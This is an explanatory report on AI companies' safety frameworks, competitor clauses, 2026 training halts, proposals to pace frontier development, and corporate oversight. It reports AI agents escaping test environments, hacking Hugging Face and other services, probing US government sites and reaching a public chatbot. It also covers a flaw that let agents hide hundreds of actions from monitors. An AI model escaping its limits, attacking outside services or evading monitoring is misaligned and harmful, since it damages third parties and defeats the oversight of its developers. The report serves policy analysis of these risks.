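Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI will not release a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical during development, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for the development itself, whether or not it plans a release. If OpenAI lacked those safeguards, it would have to stop work on the model until it had them.

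The first version of the framework, from 2023, had no clause about competitors. OpenAI added one in April 2025, saying it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" if a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, did not mention rivals' safeguards either. Under the February 2025 version, the company's adoption of its own measures depended partly on "whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google DeepMind removed that line in September 2025 but kept a weaker form of the idea. It said it might lower its security for a model no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security. It reasoned that some measures protect society only if every relevant developer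 adopts them.

Meta's February 2025 test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. That already depends on what rivals' models can do, so Meta needed no separate clause about rivals.

Williams and colleagues found explicit or implied comparisons with competitors' models in at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025, including Microsoft's and Amazon's. In 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

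All four companies signed the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for rivals. Their competitor clauses came later, apart from Anthropic's original emergency exception, which was already in place.

### Would stopping alone make anyone safer?

If a rival already sells an unfiltered model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, a careful company that keeps a similar model off the market loses customers without stopping the novice. It may also fall behind and have less influence over the industry's standards.

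Williams and colleagues accept that this sounds reasonable, but think a company would struggle to show it was true in a particular case. The company would have to establish that the rival's model had crossed the threshold, and in May 2025 Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed one. The company would also have to know that the rival's safeguards were weaker, but companies keep some of their safeguards secret.

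Even then, a company that lowers its own safeguards might add to the danger. A novice may not know that the rival's model is more helpful, or may not be able to run it. A skilled attacker might get further with two models than with either alone. And if a model sometimes gives dangerous health advice, more people will be exposed to such advice and harmed when a second company releases a similar model.

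The argument is weakest for loss of control. A terrorist can use one model instead of another, but one model's escape does not make another's less likely. If two poorly controlled models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. Escaped models might also exchange code or strategies, which would make them harder to contain.

### How small exceptions add up

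A competitor clause can raise risk even if every company applies it accurately. Imagine two companies that alternate releases. Each allows itself to release a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one its rival offers, because it considers an increase of that size small. If the rival's model starts at a risk of 100, the next seven releases look like this:

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
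| Risk | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 | 177 | 195 |

Each increase becomes the starting point for the next, so after seven releases the risk has nearly doubled (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95) without either company breaking its own rule. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which one developer abandons its safeguards and the others quickly lower theirs to keep up.

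The problem is that the baseline moves. If both companies had measured every model against the original 100, the second release would already have exceeded the limit. European transport regulators compare more safely by requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. A regulator would be very unlikely to let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor's planes had crashed more often.

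OpenAI's clause does the most to prevent companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to one another. Before lowering its safeguards in response to a rival, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

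The requirement to stay more protective compares safeguards, so OpenAI could meet it with a much more capable model that has slightly better filters than the rival's but could still be more dangerous. It would also let OpenAI weaken its safeguards almost to the level of a reckless rival's. The requirement would stop the ratchet in the example if it meant that OpenAI's model had to be less dangerous than the rival's.

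Anthropic's clause in version 2 had weaker conditions, requiring the company to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and to invest significantly in persuading the American government to act. Google DeepMind's passages on rivals and Meta's definition contain no comparable conditions. None of the four sets a fixed limit on risk that would apply regardless of what competitors did.

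### OpenAI's halts

In 2026, OpenAI slowed down at least once because of a written rule. On 7 August, it announced that it could not "rule out Critical capability" in cyberattack for its Astra model. It slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its framework required, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

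OpenAI had already halted some training after the Hugging Face incident in July, in which its models also hacked four other services, according to Fortune (2026). It immediately stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

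The second halt followed another escape on 20 September, when an agent working on a search task got around the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. Five days later OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its latest models, as well as their internal use with tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's public service for developers kept running.

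OpenAI paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government sites, and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026). The company expected to pause again as AI developed. President Trump had said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI could not count on the government to make its rivals slow down too.

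OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This was six days after the pause was announced, but OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October. It did not restart the run in which the agent had escaped. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

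The September halt is good evidence that OpenAI will interrupt expensive work when an agent escapes. It is weaker evidence that the company would do so for a danger only it knew about, because lawmakers and the press were already watching OpenAI closely. Engineers could also fix that problem within days. By contrast, if a company found that a model had dangerous aims and nobody knew how to correct them, it could not set a date for resuming, and its rivals could overtake it in the meantime.

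OpenAI also judged for itself when it was safe to resume. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to Reuters, OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

### Anthropic's delay

In a talk at CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, Amodei said Anthropic had held back the first Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the new technology was.

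Anthropic paused some advanced training in the summer of 2026 because of concern about rogue agents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The company had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had escaped their test environments. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic froze part of its reinforcement learning, stopped non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

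The November delay was different because no incident prompted it. Anthropic decided that its alignment and security were not yet good enough for its next generation of models, so it postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei wrote that pretraining would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company would postpone it further if necessary.

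Amodei called the delay "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the delay set an American company's progress back by the full six weeks, it would use up between 12% and 23% of a 6 to 12 month lead over China. That is a real sacrifice for a company that thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

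Six weeks is only 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) goes further and argues that making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. On this view, a company or country that stops first may change what its rivals do. Competitor clauses leave out this possibility when they treat rivals' behaviour as fixed.

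| Halt in 2026 | What stopped | For how long | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer | "Great cost and delays" from the wider security work |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal tool use of its latest models | Until 1 October, six days after the announcement | A real competitive cost |
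| Anthropic, summer | Some advanced training | Temporarily | None given |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A "very substantial" delay |

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

When Anthropic disclosed its summer pause, Nolan called it the second leading AI laboratory to reveal one, after OpenAI. Both companies had recently disclosed escapes by their agents, which gave them a reason to explain publicly how they were responding. Companies can also postpone a training run without telling anyone, so outsiders can't tell how often Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI have done so.

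The leaders of the other companies have given little sign that they would stop alone. Around the time Anthropic dropped its promise, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor. Anthropic has since done so for a few weeks. Zuckerberg has objected to even a month's delay, which makes a voluntary halt at Meta less likely. Musk has kept building xAI's models despite his own warnings.

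## How the companies propose to slow down together

A company that slows down alone risks losing its lead to a rival that doesn't. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for "pacing", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Under Anthropic's plan, every developer would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. OpenAI wants developers to agree on how far AI may surpass people before the developers have shown that their safeguards are good enough.

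*The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. Pacing, in his comparison, is choosing not to fit the car with a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until somebody can turn the engine off.

### What changed in 2026

In July, 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*), but did not ask for a slowdown to begin.

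By September Amodei was asking for the slowdown itself. One of his reasons was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. Outside evidence came in November, when METR published its assessment of Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. METR cautioned that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the estimate is right, a safety team that once had a year to study each generation of models now has about six months.

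His other reason was the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agents' attacks did little harm, but Amodei thought a more capable group of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, because milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Within days, Altman, Musk and other leaders also said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They were under pressure to respond because Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from Anthropic.

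### Anthropic's plan

Amodei proposed three steps in September. The first was for each company to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.

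Without embedded evaluators, outsiders could not verify the other steps. A company could promise not to use a new model for research and then secretly do so. Without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and has since begun working with some. According to ABC News, Altman called the idea a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. The third was an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China. The easiest version would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

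Amodei compares such a limit with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that a country gives up little strategic advantage by going "only somewhat fast" instead of extremely fast. The comparison is weaker on verification, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is computing. Amodei welcomed a much smaller first step, the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House has agreed with China.

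In November he turned the plan into five principles for American legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would keep AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
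- The authorities would slow development by "blocking the training or deployment" of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Amodei would let the government block a company from using a model internally as well as from releasing it, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He wants the law to set a minimum that states could exceed. A company that complied could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness, according to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes and endorses.

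### The waiting period

Companies have used AI for years in routine parts of AI research, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build another, with nobody involved or able to follow the work. Amodei thinks any company would be unwise to allow that, and wants a clear line somewhere between the two.

He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could later lengthen the period substantially. If a developer finished a model on 1 March, for example, a 60-day rule would require its researchers to use older models for their work on new ones until 30 April. In the meantime, they could test the new model, look for signs of misalignment and fix any problems they found.

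Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own. After it finishes training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The rule is voluntary and restricts only Anthropic, so if the company sold the model during those two weeks, a competitor could use it for AI research while Anthropic's own staff could not.

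A legal version would have to define which models it covers. If only a significantly better model triggered the wait, a developer might be able to produce ten models in a row, each 3% better than the last, without triggering it, even though the tenth would be 34% better than the starting point (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, LessWrong forum contributor annawang (2026) suggests covering a model once it is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so that small gains would add up until they triggered the rule. The developer would make this judgement first, and would face a penalty for wrongly claiming that a model was not covered.

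Under this design, the developer would send the auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, which would start a waiting period before the model could be used. The wait would begin at 10 days and could rise to 90, because some dangers take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together. The auditor could approve early use in an emergency, for example if another model was already causing damage and the new one could counter it.

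The developer could continue training the model during the wait. annawang gives two reasons for allowing this. If the wait stopped training, developers would submit fewer intermediate versions for testing. Better algorithms would also accumulate in the meantime and could cause a sudden jump when training resumed.

### How much time a wait would buy

Waiting to use a new model slows a developer's research less than the length of the wait might suggest, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. They lose only the extra help the new one would have given. But these delays add up over several generations of models, and they matter more as AI does more of the research.

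Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimated the effect with a model of AI progress that tracks two milestones, the full automation of AI research and of nearly all white-collar work. His estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, which he considers generous. The results are medians of very wide ranges.

| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
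|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks later | About 2 months later |
| Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The 14-day rule applies to each new model, so for white-collar work it would cause a total delay of about 28 days. That is useful, but it is about 8% of the extra year that Amodei hopes to gain for safety research. Lifland expects the longer wait to cause a delay of at most 5 months, which is still less than half of that year.

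Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining its next model will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during those six weeks, so much of the progress would happen anyway. If he is right, a two-week wait for every new model would slow AI more than a single six-week delay. It would also let a company practice a technique it may later need to use for longer.

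### Two criticisms from people who want more

Lifland supports the first three principles and calls the waiting period promising, but would make it longer. He and his colleagues have discussed a rule under which only AI trained at least nine months earlier could assist AI research. He is less convinced by rules that block a model until safety has caught up, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputed judgements. He would rather limit the computing power companies can use for AI research.

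A limit on research computing would be easier to check than an argument about safety, but it would have to cover a company's whole research effort. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A rule that covered only larger training runs would miss those models, including some that advanced the frontier.

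The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the approach more strongly. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing to 85 km/h when the driver ought to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI that nobody can stop. Even if all progress ceased during each wait, the 14-day rule would then gain only 84 days (6 × 14).

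His assumption about progress favours Anthropic, and his figure is three times the longer of Lifland's two estimates for a 14-day wait. The estimate still depends on how many generations remain, which nobody knows.

Häggström's deeper objection is that Amodei thinks a wait of 60 to 90 days would be right but won't adopt it alone. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do. Amodei could reply that by waiting longer alone, Anthropic would lose its influence over less careful developers. The objection is hardest to answer for waits of between 14 and 60 days, because Anthropic has not explained why it can't wait longer than two weeks.

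### OpenAI's plan

*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its plan on 30 November, hours after Anthropic's. Amodei's waiting period would delay developers' use of each new model in their research, while OpenAI's plan would cap a model's capabilities until its developer proves that it can manage them.

The plan's first principle is to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. The second principle is that a developer must show it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each threshold. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment.

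According to Constantin, the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A developer might have to prove, for example, that its monitors catch nearly every attempt by a model to hide its actions. Monitoring is a sensible place to start because a developer that can't see what its models do can't properly test most of its other safeguards.

Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if a company exceeded it. They want society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, called OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh if somebody other than the developer decides when a limit can rise, but OpenAI has not named anyone to make that decision. Amodei's plan is more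 complete on this point because it includes licensed testers, embedded evaluators and a government agency.

OpenAI wants shared rules because it believes a cautious company would otherwise fall behind, as it says it did during its September halt. The same month, Altman asked the UN Security Council for common standards on frontier AI.

### Perplexity

A limit on intelligence requires a way to measure it, and OpenAI proposes perplexity. During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, or fragment of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it did not see in training, and a lower score is better, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains.

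To calculate it, the developer finds the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then takes the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n]

If the model gives the right token a probability of one quarter every time, each negative logarithm is log 4, so the average is also log 4 and its exponential is 4. The model is as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely options. A model that alternates between probabilities of one half and one eighth also scores 4, because the average of log 2 and log 8 is log 4.

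OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which researchers also call "loss", measured on its own internal source code, which it keeps out of training. The first two columns below give figures Pachocki published, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two follow from the formula, and the last is a geometric average.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
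|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began producing major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Future models that Pachocki expects to have transformative new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

### Pachocki's case for the measure

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods for developing modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict or compress a vast amount of text, rather than designing one skill at a time. Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, because a computer can store predictable text in fewer bits. To predict the next line of a program well, a model has to learn something about what the program does. OpenAI therefore calls perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, its "closest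 approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity also gives developers a single number early, before they spend months teaching a model to use tools or talk to customers. It reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. For that reason, a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thought it was directionally much better than measuring computing power alone. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric to set limits around.

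Pachocki asks developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He published OpenAI's figures even though they show competitors where the company stands. The figures also support the case for urgency, because its models' loss fell much faster in 2026 than before.

Nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to do at a given loss, so a limit of 0.70 might come too late for one danger and needlessly early for another. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear where on OpenAI's chart. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI tests on a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of how the company measured it.

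### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three problems with using it as a limit.

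Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The Japanese site oaoage (2026) relays another pair of Kaplan's figures: GPT-4.5 has a loss of about 0.876 and scores 137, while o3 has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149. An agreement not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

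Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training, so a limit on loss would not have restricted it.

Kaplan also thinks developers could manipulate the number by changing what they train on or how they format the test. For instance, a developer close to the limit could train on less text that resembles the test, which would worsen the model's loss without making it less capable at other things.

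His last objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and "that may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki himself has warned that models trained hard on difficult goals can learn to justify whatever achieves them, which is a reason to worry about this.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) adds to these doubts by proving that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model, because it also depends on confidence. For example, a model that gives the right token a probability of 90% in nine cases out of ten, but only 0.01% in the tenth, has a perplexity of about 2.8. A second model that always gives the right token 45% and a wrong one 55% has a perplexity of about 2.2, where lower is better, even though its best guess is never correct. Real models are unlikely to differ so strangely, but a small difference in perplexity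 is weak evidence about which of two models is more capable.

Kaplan would combine measurements of a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants evaluators inside companies. The combined measurements would be harder to manipulate than a single number, and they would track the danger that worries him most, recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But companies would have to agree on several limits instead of one, and a company that exceeded one limit could argue that the others mattered more.

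The companies can't yet compare their figures on either system. Each measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but not how low they are. A shared test would solve this only if nobody had trained on it, so an independent evaluator could keep its text secret.

Kaplan's charts also include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 says the November model is much better than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Limits that applied only to released models would not have covered any of the three.

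### The other companies

Google DeepMind has no comparable plan for pacing, but Hassabis has proposed a testing body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Legg has called Amodei's September proposal worth considering. Musk has agreed that AI should slow down but has not offered a plan for xAI. Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown.

A limit that only Anthropic and OpenAI accepted might still help, since they are among the leading developers. But the more they slowed, the sooner Google, Meta or xAI could overtake them, and the harder their promise would be to keep.

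A slowdown that reduced developers' spending on chips would hurt Nvidia's business. Nvidia has nevertheless joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the only safety agreement that covers all of these American companies.

### The White House Accord

The companies signed the Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. His administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the agreement is not specifically about systems far more capable than people. Its commitments are voluntary. Altman, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that the signatories had agreed to establish standards and best practices to make their systems safer. Amodei says the Accord also recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

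In December, Reuters reported the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

None of these commitments requires a company to slow down, but they could make a later agreement easier, because an auditor already working with a developer could check whether it observes a waiting period or stays within a limit. How much the auditor could check would depend on access. Amodei wants evaluators to see almost everything an employee can, whereas a company could satisfy an ordinary auditor with selected documents.

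Competition law is another obstacle. Regulators are suspicious when rivals agree to delay their products, because companies can use such agreements to keep prices high. Partly for this reason, Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Altman said publicly in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, according to ABC News. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki's proposal would also let each company adopt the limits individually. That may reduce the legal risk, but any company could then abandon its limits unilaterally, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

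## Who can overrule a company's leaders on safety

Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model that the company's safety staff think is too dangerous. At OpenAI, a committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the business could block the release. At Anthropic, a trust chooses most of the directors, who could overrule the chief executive or replace him. Google DeepMind has internal safety councils but answers to its parent company, Alphabet. At Meta and xAI, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk control enough votes to remove any director who opposes them.

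Formal powers like these may fail in a real conflict, because staff and investors can refuse to accept a decision that the overseers had the right to make, as has happened once at OpenAI.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. OpenAI was then a non-profit whose directors controlled its commercial subsidiary. Investors had no vote on the dismissal, so the decision was formally final.

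The OpenAI board's removal of Altman lasted four days. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. The board reinstated him, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

OpenAI's directors had legal control of the company but could not stop the people who made it valuable from leaving. If they had left, the directors might have had the models but hardly anyone to work on them, while the same researchers continued their work at Microsoft without the non-profit's mission.

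*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. So the episode doesn't show that staff would side with a chief executive who wanted to release a dangerous model. The directors gave few details of their complaint, and employees might have reacted differently to test results showing that a model could help someone kill millions. But employees who own shares would have a financial reason to doubt such results, and they could still leave.

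### OpenAI after the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only 26% of it but keeps control, because it alone can appoint and remove the directors. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, finds it unusual for a minority owner to have such control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained these terms in return for not opposing the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out OpenAI's promises to California.

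OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company, examines a risky model's test results and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, can reject the recommendation. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then reverse that decision.

Early in 2025, OpenAI (2025) described this committee as able to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The agreement with California gave the committee the stronger power to halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Without that power, managers could bypass the committee by setting lax thresholds.

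The committee's explicit power to halt a model applies to releases, so it would not have stopped the unreleased agents in the Hugging Face incident. The committee can also require changes to safety procedures, which could cover such cases if it learned of the danger in time.

When OpenAI's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only its mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company's restructuring, thinks this rule is the most important of the twenty concessions that the attorneys general won. If holding back a model would cost OpenAI $5 billion, for example, directors may not treat the loss to shareholders as a reason to release it. But OpenAI believes it has to stay at the frontier to fulfil its mission, so a director could still argue that OpenAI needs the $5 billion for its mission.

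The foundation's independence is also in doubt because many of its directors sit on the business's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delaware partly addressed this problem by requiring at least two foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, to be off the business's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who attends meetings of the business's board but can't vote.

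Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, doubts that the new arrangement would work better than the old one in a crisis. He told Gioino that Altman selected the current board, and that if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen it. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. Anthropic's filing is public, so outsiders can examine its structure in more detail.

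### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must leave shareholders' financial interests out of safety decisions.

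The public benefit corporation form mostly protects directors who want to be cautious. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have failed in their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public as well. But the form leaves them wide discretion over how to balance the two. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue over that balance, but not other people whom a model might harm.

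Anthropic gives an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a say in choosing its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in its success. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It can now elect and remove four of seven.

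If Dario Amodei insisted on a dangerous release, the trustees could not vote on it, but they could urge their four directors to stop him and replace any who refused. Those directors could then order him to hold the model back, or dismiss him. This could take weeks, whereas a company can release a finished model in a day. Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about some important actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

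The procedure for an ordinary release is less clear. According to the Future of Life Institute, under the company's 2025 policy Amodei and the executive responsible for the policy made the decision, and it then went to the board and the trust before the company proceeded. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on such a question.

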